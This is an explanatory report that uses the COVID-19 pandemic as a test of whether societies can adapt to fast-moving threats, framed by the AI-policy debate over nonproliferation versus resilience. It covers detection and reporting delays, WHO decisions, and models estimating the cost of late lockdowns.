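# COVID-19 as a test of how well societies adapt to new, fast-moving threats

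## Resilience, prevention and why COVID-19 is used as a test

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus. Doctors documented the first cases in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and by March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) was calling the outbreak a pandemic. No country had a vaccine, and governments, companies and households had to change what they did while the virus was spreading. People kept apart, laboratories built tests, firms developed vaccines, and ministers used emergency powers. The pandemic is the largest recent case of societies meeting a new, fast-growing threat mostly by adapting to it.

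That record is relevant to a dispute in AI policy. AI may make some harms possible or much easier to cause, such as automated cyberattacks or the deliberate release of a pathogen. One camp wants to counter these threats by keeping the most dangerous capabilities in few hands. Another expects that effort to fail and wants societies to get better at limiting and absorbing the harm. The pandemic offers some evidence on whether societies can do this.

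Prevention is action to stop a threat from arising, or from reaching those who would use or spread it. Nonproliferation applies prevention to AI by limiting how many actors can obtain powerful capabilities, for instance through export controls on hardware, licences for developers, or a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Adaptation means changes in behaviour, technology and institutions that reduce the harm from a threat that already exists. Resilience is a society's capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm. It is broader than adaptation because it includes preparations made before the harm occurs, such as a state stockpiling masks before anyone is ill.

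### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the claim at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think people and organisations can remain in control of it. They recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks.

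Their definition comes from *Resilience*, a law review article on emerging technologies by Marchant and Stevens (2017). At its simplest, resilience is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". The system may change a good deal, so long as it keeps its core functions. Marchant and Stevens divide this capacity into two parts. When a storm hits a local electricity grid, for example, one part is how few households lose power, and the other is how quickly the company reconnects those that do. Resilience measures take effect only after something has gone wrong, but somebody has to plan them beforehand. The article's examples include stockpiles, redundant systems and emergency authority for regulators.

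Narayanan and Kapoor extend the idea to shocks that have not yet hurt anyone. A developer might release an open-weight model with a new offensive capability, or a thief might steal the parameters of a proprietary one. Resilience then means making harm less likely after the shock as well as less severe if it comes. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protection for the foundations of democratic society, such as a free press and equitable labour markets, against shocks of any kind;
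- groundwork for good defences and good policy, such as research funding, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation;
- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system (one far beyond human abilities) harder to control, such as open model releases and a variety of competing regulators.

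They regard the first three groups as policies that nobody will regret, and recommend the fourth only cautiously.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation on practical and strategic grounds. The practical objection is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. Enforcement would take unprecedented international coordination and would have to grow harsher as the technology got cheaper. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* returns to the burden of enforcement and notes that nuclear nonproliferation at least had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. The strategic objection is that restriction leaves a society brittle. If a few companies supply every application, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the world's Windows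 computers. And a government that relies on secrecy for safety has few other defenses once a model leaks.

So they would put the main defences downstream, at the points where an attacker has to act in the world. These include filters and browser protections against fraudulent email, and controls on buying the materials for biological weapons. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, reaches a similar position from a different starting point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that leading models may gain dangerous capabilities, and proposes that societies use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. On this view, a head start helps only if someone uses it, so the thing to measure is how quickly societies adapt.

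Marchant and Stevens write that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Their example is the genetic modification of an influenza virus to make it more contagious. They name AI, however, as a technology best managed through resilience, because its gravest risks were then (in 2017) diffuse and distant. A pathogen engineered with the help of AI would fall under both examples, and their scheme does not settle whether precaution or resilience should take priority.

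### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a more exact account of adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and ask what else a society can change. In their account, harm happens in three steps: someone uses an AI system dangerously, this causes some initial harm, and that harm has further effects. Adaptation can stop the process before any of these steps.

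The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to a particular recipient) to steal a company's secrets. The company can help *avoid* the attack by making its staff's names and contact details hard to find. It can *defend* itself with training and with software that flags suspect messages, so that fewer attempts succeed. And it can prepare a *remedy* by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that the stolen files are worth less to buyers.

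Bernardi and colleagues offer all this as a complement to controls on AI capabilities, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly do without such controls. Both groups agree that controls will weaken. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, was advertising the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues worry about the pace of adaptation. Society has to repeatedly identify a risk, find a response, put it in place and check whether it worked, and AI may raise new problems faster than institutions can complete this cycle. They note that measures against smoking took decades after its dangers were widely understood.

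We can learn little from COVID-19 about measures that prevent outbreaks, such as screening purchases of dangerous biological materials. Screening counts as adaptation to AI because it leaves the models unchanged, but it is also disease prevention because it stops the outbreak from happening. By the time most governments acted on COVID-19, the virus was passing from person to person, and they could only defend against it and remedy the harm. If societies did this badly, that is evidence against plans to absorb an outbreak, but it doesn't weaken the case for screening and may strengthen it.

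### Why COVID-19 is a fair first test

COVID-19 was new, so countries could not simply use countermeasures they already had (the tests, vaccines, drugs and protective items used against a disease). Its growth was visible from one week to the next, while institutions tend to work in months. It reached every part of the world, so we can compare how many governments responded. Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, so nobody can explain a poor response by saying the threat was unimaginable.

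Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, compared the pandemic with AI as early as May 2020, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, and concluded that even a gradual arrival of advanced AI might go badly. COVID-19 is only a first test, however, because a virus, unlike a human attacker, does not make plans.

Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, show the scale of the harm most clearly. The newest global estimate, in WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), is 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023 (95% uncertainty interval 20.6 to 23.6 million). Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the same period, so about two more people died for every death reported. Some of them had unrecorded COVID-19, and others died because hospitals were overwhelmed or care was disrupted. The worst year was 2021, when 10.4 million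 excess deaths brought total deaths to 17.9% above the expected number. Global life expectancy fell from 73 years in 2019 to 71 in 2021, about where it had been a decade earlier.

Statisticians prefer this measure because it needs only the total number of deaths and a forecast of what that total would have been without the pandemic. It does not depend on who was tested or what a doctor wrote on the death certificate. But much of the world lacks even a full count of deaths. According to WHO, mortality data were less than half complete in every low-income country.

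The earlier WHO estimate shows how much modelling this requires. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with an interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. The order of magnitude is secure, though the exact total is uncertain. Only 100 countries had monthly national figures. For most of the others, the team predicted deaths using measures such as the share of tests that were positive and the strictness of lockdowns. India accounts for almost a third of the total, and its figure is based on records from 17 of its 36 states and territories. Estimates can be wrong even where records are good. The standard method gave Germany 195,000 excess deaths, which the team cut to 122,000 after tracing the error to an adjustment of older data and to the curve fitted through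 them.

The 22.1 million represents the harm that remained after societies had adapted, plus any harm caused by the response itself. It is a separate and harder question how many people would have died if nobody had adapted.

### Growth and delay

Most of what went right or wrong in the pandemic depended on timing, and a little arithmetic explains why.

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If *R* is 3, one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. Above 1 the epidemic grows, and below 1 it shrinks. *R* on its own gives no speed, since a disease that takes a year to pass on spreads slowly however many people each patient infects. Suppose that on average *G* days go by between one person's infection and the infections that he or she causes. After *t* days the number of new infections has grown by a factor of *R*^(*t*/*G*). The doubling time,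 *T*, is the time in which infections double, and setting the factor equal to 2 gives

*T* = *G* × ln 2 / ln *R*.

Epidemics can grow much faster than they shrink. With *R* = 3 and *G* = 5 days, infections double about every 3.2 days. If people halve their contacts and *R* drops to 1.5, the doubling time rises to about 8.5 days. If they bring *R* down to 0.9, infections fall, but they halve only about every 33 days.

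Now suppose that a government takes a measure that stops the growth, and takes it *d* days later than it could have. Infections on day *t* are *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*), where *N* is the number at the start. Divide the figure for day *t* + *d* by the figure for day *t*, and both *N* and *t* cancel. What is left is the cost of the delay:

infections are multiplied by 2^(*d*/*T*).

When infections double every three days, delaying action by a week multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about 5. A 30-day delay allows ten doublings, which multiplies them by about 1,000. For a given delay, the factor is the same whether ten people are infected or ten thousand. This makes early decisions difficult, because a delay looks harmless when the numbers are small.

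| Doubling time | 7 days' delay | 14 days' delay | 30 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times | 1,024 times |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 5 times | 32 times |
| 12 days | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 5.7 times |

The same rule applies to the supply of countermeasures. A laboratory network that doubles its output every two weeks is growing remarkably fast by the standards of any industry. But if infections double every three days, the network still falls behind by a factor of about 13 every two weeks.

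No epidemic follows the formula for long. A thousand infections that doubled every three days would pass a million in a month, a billion in two, and more than a hundred times the world's population in three. Growth slows well before that, partly because people who have recovered have some immunity, and partly because people change their behaviour once they hear of deaths nearby, often without waiting for an order. The one-week figures are therefore a fair guide to the early phase, before many people have changed their behaviour, while the one-month figures are closer to a ceiling. A delay in official action also does less harm than the formula implies if the public has already begun to take precautions.

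A society that relies on adaptation has to do several things well while this clock runs. It has to notice the threat. The detection interval is the time from a pathogen's first spread to knowledge good enough to act on. It has to decide what to do, usually on incomplete evidence, and use tests to find where the infection is. It has to counter the disease with vaccines and drugs. The response time is the time from identifying a threat to getting a countermeasure to most of those who need it. Countries have to cooperate, because a virus that circulates in one of them can return to all the others. They also have to keep pace with variants, versions of the virus with distinctive sets of mutations, any of which may restart the clock. Throughout the emergency, governments have to keep their legal authority to act and the trust of the people whose behaviour they want to change.

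## Detecting the virus and raising the alarm

By the time doctors in Wuhan recognised a new disease, the virus had probably been passing between people for six to eight weeks. Nobody recorded the first infection, so researchers have had to work out its date from the virus's genes.

Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, used a molecular clock to estimate when the first person was infected. A virus picks up small copying errors at a fairly steady rate as it spreads (for this coronavirus, about two a month across the genome). The number of differences between two samples therefore shows roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor. From 583 genomes sampled in China between December 2019 and April 2020, the team dated the common ancestor to about 9 December. But people were already ill before then, so some early branches of the virus's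 family tree must have died out before anyone sampled them. To estimate how much earlier the outbreak began, the team simulated outbreaks that started with one infected person, measured how long each took to produce the common ancestor of its surviving branches, and kept the results that fitted the date of the first known case.

The date of the first infection is disputed. Newspaper reports of Chinese government data mention a patient on 17 November 2019, which would put the first infection around 4 November. The earliest case in the scientific literature dates from 1 December, which would move the first infection to about 17 November. Roberts, Rossman and Jarić also arrived at 17 November, using a different method, in *Dating first cases of COVID-19* (2021).

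Hardly anything could have revealed the outbreak at this stage. In the main analysis by Pekar and colleagues, about nine people (range 2 to 26) had caught the virus by 1 December, and hospital admissions did not rise until mid-December or later. By New Year there were about 1,000 infections in a city of 11 million. About 70% of the simulated outbreaks died out, typically after a single infection. A system sensitive enough to detect the first few cases would therefore raise many alarms about outbreaks that would have died out anyway.

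### From the wards to WHO

On 24 December doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old patient to a private laboratory. Three days later the laboratory's staff telephoned to say they had found a new coronavirus. That day Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another hospital, reported three members of one family with an unexplained pneumonia, and reasoned that they were unlikely to all fall ill together unless the disease was infectious. A second company had sequenced the virus by 29 December, but its staff did not know that other patients had the same illness and missed the importance of their result. *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology by the Congressional Research Service for the US Congress, covers the next two days almost hour by hour.

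On the afternoon of 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice asking them to report such cases. Someone leaked it online within 12 minutes, and a second notice, sent that evening, leaked within 10. The next morning a Chinese business news outlet confirmed the notices by calling the commission's public hotline. A user of ProMED, an American mailing list about outbreaks, posted a machine translation of the story at 12:59 p.m. Wuhan time. Thirty-nine minutes later, the commission made its first public statement, which reported 27 cases.

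WHO learned of the outbreak that day from the ProMED post, an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, and the commission's bulletin, which staff at WHO's China office noticed. This account comes from *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its member states' request. None of the three was a notification from China's government.

The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks to WHO, give a country 48 hours to assess an urgent event. The country then has 24 hours to notify WHO if the event meets two of four conditions, which include being unusual and carrying a significant risk of international spread. WHO can also ask a country to verify a report from another source, and the country must answer within 24 hours. China briefed WHO on 3 January about 44 cases. Whether China met the 24-hour deadline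 for answering depends on when WHO formally requested verification, which the Congressional Research Service dates to 1 January and the Panel to 3 January. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

The first formal worldwide alert came twelve days after the first sample, whereas in 2002–03 China took more than two months to report SARS, an earlier coronavirus epidemic. Information moved more slowly after the alert. On 1 January Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors", and the provincial health commission reportedly told genomics companies to stop testing samples from the city and destroy those they had. Two days later police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates in a private chat group. The city's official case count fell from 59 on 5 January to 41 on 11 January and stayed there until 16 January. Two political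 meetings took place in Wuhan during this period. Officials stated that no new cases had appeared since 3 January. If infections doubled every 4.1 days, as in simulations by Pekar and colleagues, they would have grown about ninefold between 3 and 16 January.

### The genome and the question of contagion

Laboratories need a virus's genome to design a test for it. An Associated Press investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the genome by 2 January. Two other government laboratories and a Shanghai team under Zhang Yongzhen had it by 5 January. China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang's team posted the sequence anyway on 11 January, and the state laboratories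 released theirs within about a day. On 12 January, Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) later reported that, as early as 6 January, health officials in Beijing had shut the laboratory of another scientist who sequenced the virus.

The nine-day delay in releasing the genome, from 2 to 11 January, mattered outside China. WHO published its first protocol for a test on 13 January, two days after the release, so releasing the genome earlier would probably have brought the test forward by about nine days. Scientists in Thailand identified a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. If infections double every 4.1 days, they grow about 4.6-fold in nine days.

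Confirming that the virus spread between people took longer still. Zhang Jixian had inferred it from one family on 27 December. In another family, a woman had visited the seafood market at the centre of the first investigation, but her husband and son, who had similar chest scans, had not. On 14 January a WHO expert spoke of "limited" transmission, mainly within families, and WHO's regional office repeated this on 19 January. On 20 January, 24 days after Zhang's report, Chinese experts confirmed person-to-person spread on national television and said that health workers had caught the virus. By the time Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, two days before the Lunar New Year, millions of residents had already left to see their families.

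### A split committee

WHO's highest alert at the time was a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general decides whether to declare one on the advice of an emergency committee of outside experts, which met by teleconference on 22 and 23 January. China reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The committee accepted that the virus was spreading between people and had a preliminary estimate of 1.4 to 2.5 for its reproduction number, but members still disagreed about what to advise. According to WHO (2020), several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, "given its restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

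The committee met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared the emergency that day. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) gives 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries. Confirmed cases in China had risen almost fourteenfold in a week. A virus that doubles every four days grows just over threefold in a week, so much of the rise must have come from doctors and laboratories detecting existing infections. At its first meeting, the committee had therefore relied on a count that was far too low.

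### What the monitoring systems could detect

Other countries had their own systems for detecting outbreaks and did not rely wholly on reports from Beijing, but those systems gave little warning. The fullest account of why, which concerns the United States, is *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center. It traces the failure to three assumptions: that a threat would make people visibly ill before it spread widely, that the existing tests for specific pathogens would be enough, and that countries would report outbreaks in time.

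American health agencies relied on visible illness when they tracked symptoms in emergency rooms. Hospitals send in data on each visit, and software raises an alert when the totals stand out from the normal pattern for the season. COVID-19 reached the United States at the height of the influenza season, its symptoms looked like influenza, and doctors did not routinely test for which virus a patient had, so the extra cases did not stand out. The data also miss people without access to a doctor and people without symptoms. The Independent Panel's companion narrative, *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, cites reviews in which 17% to 20% of infected people never developed symptoms. Others passed the virus on before they felt ill.

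Laboratory reporting and BioWatch both relied on tests for specific pathogens. Clinical laboratories report diagnoses of listed diseases to health authorities, which works well for measles but cannot detect a virus that has no test. Even after a test for the new virus existed, federal rules kept most American laboratories from using their own versions until late February. BioWatch, which the federal government started in 2003 to detect a biological attack, has about 600 air collectors in more than thirty jurisdictions. Staff take the samples to laboratories, which test for the genetic signatures of particular agents and produce a result 12 to 36 hours after capture. BioWatch played no part in the pandemic because it was designed to detect a known agent released into the air, usually outdoors, and this was an unknown virus spreading from person to person indoors.

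Trust in prompt reporting rested on the International Health Regulations, which nobody can enforce. A country that reports an outbreak early may lose trade and travel immediately, while other countries get most of the benefit. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues regard China's delay in reporting the virus as the predictable result.

Genetic evidence collected later suggests the virus was spreading within several American cities by late January 2020, weeks before any public health action there. The available tests went mainly to people with symptoms who had recently travelled from Wuhan, which made local spread nearly impossible to find.

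### Hard to detect, and slow to report

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study protocol, distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to report one. The delays up to 30 January fall fairly clearly into those caused by limited capacity to detect the virus and those caused by unwillingness to report it.

| Interval | Delay | Main cause |
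|---|---|---|
| First infection to the first doctor's report (27 December) | 40 to 53 days | Too few cases to notice |
| Laboratory finds a new coronavirus (27 December) to official announcement (9 January) | 13 days | Slow disclosure |
| Genome decoded (2 January) to publication (11 January) | 9 days | Ban on publication |
| Family cluster reported (27 December) to confirmed spread between people (20 January) | 24 days | Withheld cases, and demand for firm proof |
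| Criteria for an emergency probably met (22 January) to declaration (30 January) | 8 days | Committee's caution |

The delays overlap, so they cannot be added together. Better technology might have shortened the first. The rest came after somebody had the relevant knowledge, and together they cover the 34 days from 27 December to 30 January. Using later Chinese data, the Associated Press calculated that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January.

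China's leaders reject the charge of concealment. Xi Jinping said that China had always given information to WHO and the world "in a most timely fashion". Health officials said the ban on publication was meant to prevent an accidental release of the pathogen and to let four state laboratories check one another's results. Wuhan's mayor said that the law barred the city from disclosing information without permission from higher authorities. These defences have some merit. China was far quicker than it had been over SARS, and GISAID, a database for sharing virus genomes, dates the first Chinese release to 10 January, a day before Zhang's post. Many governments also wasted more time in the following weeks than China had in January. But a wish for consistent results does not explain the reprimands or the frozen case counts, and the state laboratories were evidently ready to publish as soon as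 a rival had done so. WHO (2025) reported that China had still not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, which WHO had requested to investigate the virus's origin.

WHO says in its defence that its staff worked night and day to share what they had with all member states equally. It cannot compel governments to cooperate. In recordings that the Associated Press obtained, officials who praised China in public complained in private; one said that the Chinese were passing on news "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. WHO probably hoped that praise would persuade China to share more data, but it also gave other governments a more reassuring account than the one WHO's own officials believed.

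The Independent Panel called WHO's early alerts rapid and assiduous, but criticised WHO for waiting for evidence of spread between people when it could have advised countries to assume it. The Panel argued that a new respiratory infection should be assumed contagious until evidence suggests otherwise. It also thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, and said the regulations constrain rapid action more than they help it. The Panel conceded that it was judging with hindsight, but the case for assuming contagion needed little hindsight, because the family clusters were known in December and a wrong guess would have meant a few weeks of unnecessary precautions. It is less certain how much an earlier alarm would have achieved, since most governments did little even after 30 January, in what the Panel called a "lost month".

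### Monitoring since 2020

The main addition since then is wastewater monitoring. Infected people shed the virus's genetic material whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor, and one sample from a treatment plant covers everyone connected to it. During the pandemic, the method detected rises in infections four to seven days before clinical cases rose. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put federal spending on the American network at about $500 million between 2021 and 2024. They say the network covers 47% of the population when describing that investment, but 42% in their findings, which draw on official figures from July 2026. Most of the people covered are served by large urban plants, so extending the network to small towns would cost more per person. Congress paid for the network with emergency money and has never given it a permanent budget.

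Most sites still test only for pathogens on a list, so a network of them would have missed the new coronavirus in December 2019, as the hospital laboratories did. The lead of four to seven days applies to a virus for which a test already existed. Metagenomic sequencing would remove that restriction. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, compares it with what is normally there, and investigates whatever does not fit. The technique works and some sites use it, but it costs much more than a targeted test and nobody yet runs it at national scale. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want it at every American site within five years. It would still detect a virus only after enough people were infected to leave a trace, and in Wuhan at New Year fewer than one resident in 10,000 had caught the coronavirus.

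In June 2024, WHO's member states also amended the International Health Regulations to create a level of alarm above the existing emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most member states, though the United States rejected them. The director-general can declare a pandemic emergency when a disease is spreading widely across countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The committee that hesitated in January 2020 had asked instead for a level below the existing emergency, which it could have used while the evidence was still incomplete.

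## From warning to decision: what the delay of early 2020 cost

Governments had a formal warning on 30 January 2020, when WHO declared an international emergency. On 9 March, Italy became the first European country to lock down. The United Kingdom followed on 23 March, more than seven weeks after the warning. Several research teams have since estimated how many infections and deaths governments could have prevented by acting a week or two sooner.

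### Britain's lost month

The British delay is unusually well documented because a public inquiry has questioned the ministers, officials and scientists involved. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decisions, the *Module 2 Report*, in November 2025. In her statement on the report, she summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month".

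SAGE, the group of experts that advises the government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January, according to the report's second volume, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025). The advisers came to realise that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread beyond the country. Ministers did not act faster in response. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, in February, and the Cabinet did not meet during the school half-term holiday, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

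They waited partly because they thought the country was ready. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, assured Johnson's office that his department was managing the crisis effectively. The Inquiry found those assurances unjustified, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, a summary by Garden Court North, the chambers of a barrister who questioned Hancock.

The plans behind this confidence were for influenza. In 2016 the government had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in a series of exercises, and in February 2020 it applied the lessons to the coronavirus. *COVID: how incorrect assumptions and poor foresight hampered the UK's pandemic preparedness* describes the government's worst-case scenario, in which 80% of the population would be infected, half of them with symptoms. All four UK governments (in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast) knew that this meant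 a very large number of deaths. But they had no system of testing and contact tracing on the scale needed to prevent it, and no plan for a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), on preparedness, calls a legally enforced order to stay at home "hitherto unimaginable". The emergency arrangements were also unsuited to a long crisis. Roger Hargreaves, a Cabinet Office official, told the Inquiry's hearing on 22 June 2023 that they existed to handle a crisis for two weeks or perhaps a month before life returned to normal.

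Advisers also advised some ministers to hold back. The Independent's *Ministers were warned not to bring in Covid interventions ‘too early’* reports testimony from Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, that advisers had warned against acting "too early" for fear of losing public confidence. If people would tolerate restrictions for only a limited time, it made sense to save them for the peak, but nobody knew how close the peak was.

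By 3 March, a team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had fitted a model to the outbreak in Wuhan and adapted it to England's population. *The effect of social distance measures on deaths and peak demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) used the model to compare the effects of different restrictions. England's first death from COVID-19 followed on 5 March. At this stage the government aimed to slow the spread, and by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. On 16 March, the government advised people to keep their distance from others, to isolate if they had symptoms, and to quarantine if anyone in their household was ill. A week later, it ordered them to stay at home. Ireland, Spain and Austria had locked down by 16 March.

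An opposing lawyer told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Johnson's defences included surprise at how far the epidemic had advanced by early March and ignorance of how readily people without symptoms could spread the virus. The first is true but does little to excuse him, since the surprise came from a lack of testing. The second is only partly convincing, because the government's own worst case assumed that half of those infected would have no symptoms. But knowing that such people exist does not mean knowing that they infect others.

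### Divided authority in the United States

In the United States, no single government could make the decision. The states hold most of the legal power to close businesses and order people to stay at home, while the federal government controls the borders and regulates tests. From early February, President Trump barred most foreign travellers arriving from China, and on 13 March he declared a national emergency. Three days later he issued non-binding guidelines that asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. California's governor gave the first statewide order to stay at home on 19 March. Most other governors did the same over the next three weeks, but a few never did.

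Governors had the power to act but depended on federal agencies for much of the information they needed. Because of the federal limits on testing, a governor who wanted to close schools in February had few confirmed cases to justify it. Any state that acted alone could also expect the virus to return from its neighbours. But California did not have to wait for the federal government. A divided system can let some places act sooner than a central government would, though the places that act late then expose the others to infection.

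### Estimating the cost of a week

Researchers estimate the harm from waiting by modeling the epidemic as it happened, then rerunning the model with the measures introduced earlier.

Lai and colleagues (2020) used mobile phone data on travel between cities to estimate how the timing of China's response affected its epidemic. They estimated that without any measures China would have had 67 times as many cases by 29 February, a figure cited in *China's Fight Against COVID-19*, a review of the country's response. They also estimated that acting three weeks sooner would have reduced cases by 95%. The review describes another study, which found that five more days of delay would have tripled the size of the epidemic.

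Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled the spread of the virus within and between US counties. They used reported cases and deaths to infer how transmission fell from mid-March, then simulated the same fall starting one or two weeks earlier.

Two detailed models cover England. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) simulates each of the seven health service regions, models hospitals and care homes separately, and is fitted to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. It estimates 48,600 deaths up to 1 July. In its simulations, earlier action reduced that figure to 25,600, while a lockdown one week later than the real one raised it to 132,800. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) aims to avoid assumptions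 about how the disease spreads. It measures only how fast confirmed cases grew before the advice of 16 March, between that advice and lockdown, and during lockdown, then simulates both changes happening earlier.

| Model | Country | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | China | 66% fewer cases | 86% fewer cases |
| Pei and colleagues | United States | 54% fewer deaths | 89% fewer deaths |
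| Knock and colleagues | England | 47% fewer deaths | Not estimated |
| Arnold and colleagues | England | 74% fewer cases | 93% fewer cases |

The American figures come from the summary by Arnold and colleagues and cover the period to 3 May.

### Why half the deaths and not four-fifths

By the delay formula, infections that double every three days grow fivefold in a week, so acting a week sooner should prevent 80% of them. Knock and colleagues estimated a saving of about half. Part of the difference comes from the doubling time. Confirmed cases in England were growing by about 21% a day before the first measures took effect, so they doubled every 3.6 days and grew 3.8-fold in a week. Preventing that growth would leave 74% fewer cases, which is what Arnold and colleagues found. Their model is close to the delay formula, but with a measured growth rate instead of an assumed one.

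Care homes probably explain much of the remaining gap. According to Knock and colleagues, 28% of England's COVID-19 deaths up to 1 August occurred there. Infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown had reduced them elsewhere, because staff cannot keep their distance from the people they wash and feed. If earlier action had saved nobody in care homes and 74% of everyone else who died, total deaths would have fallen by roughly 53%. Arnold and colleagues estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by multiplying cases by a fixed death rate, which assumes that care homes would have benefited as much as everywhere else. They acknowledge that this is doubtful.

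An epidemic's growth may also slow before any government acts. In the American model, acting one week earlier cuts deaths to 46% of the actual number, and acting two weeks earlier cuts them to about a quarter of that. If the doubling time were fixed, each week would cut deaths by the same proportion. The most likely reason for the difference is that the virus was spreading faster in early March, before Americans had begun to stay away from one another.

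The main difficulty with all these estimates is separating the effect of government policy from that of voluntary changes in behaviour. Arnold and colleagues assume that policy caused the changes in growth, because an epidemic rarely slows by itself while most people can still catch the disease. That is a good argument against immunity as the cause, but fear may also have slowed the spread. Many people had seen the reports from Italian hospitals and would have cut their contacts whatever the government said. If so, announcing the measures a week earlier would not have brought the whole fall in transmission forward by a week. The public might also have obeyed less readily on 16 March, when fewer people had died. Both possibilities suggest that the models exaggerate the benefit of earlier action. At least one bias works the other way, since less crowded hospitals might have saved more of their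 patients.

*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), by Simon Wood and colleagues, criticises epidemic models for neglecting differences between individuals. If the people with the most contacts catch the virus first, growth slows sooner than a model that treats everyone as average would predict, and modellers may credit the lockdown with a slowdown that had another cause. This effect probably explains little of the first wave's decline. Knock and colleagues estimate that even by December 2020, only 8% to 22% of people had been infected, depending on the region.

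*Estimating time-dependent contact* tests this more directly, using a model of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. It simulates starting each of three lockdowns 7 or 14 days earlier and counts hospital admissions over the following 50 days. Admissions fell substantially in most cases, but starting the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect. People's contacts had already been declining before that lockdown began. The value of an earlier order therefore depends on whether people are already reducing their contacts, and it was probably greatest in March 2020, when most people were still living much as usual.

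### The argument over 23,000

The Inquiry took its best-known number from Knock and colleagues. It stated in its executive summary that modelling had "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation told the Inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the word "established" overstated the certainty of a model. The published range supports this objection, since it runs from 15,900 to 38,400 deaths with earlier action, a reduction of anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. An earlier version of the same work, Imperial College London's *COVID-19 in England*, put the reduction at 57%, from 36,700 deaths to 15,700.

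The regulator's other point was about what the model simulated. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the figure to the Inquiry, confirmed that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The Inquiry had described the figure as the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

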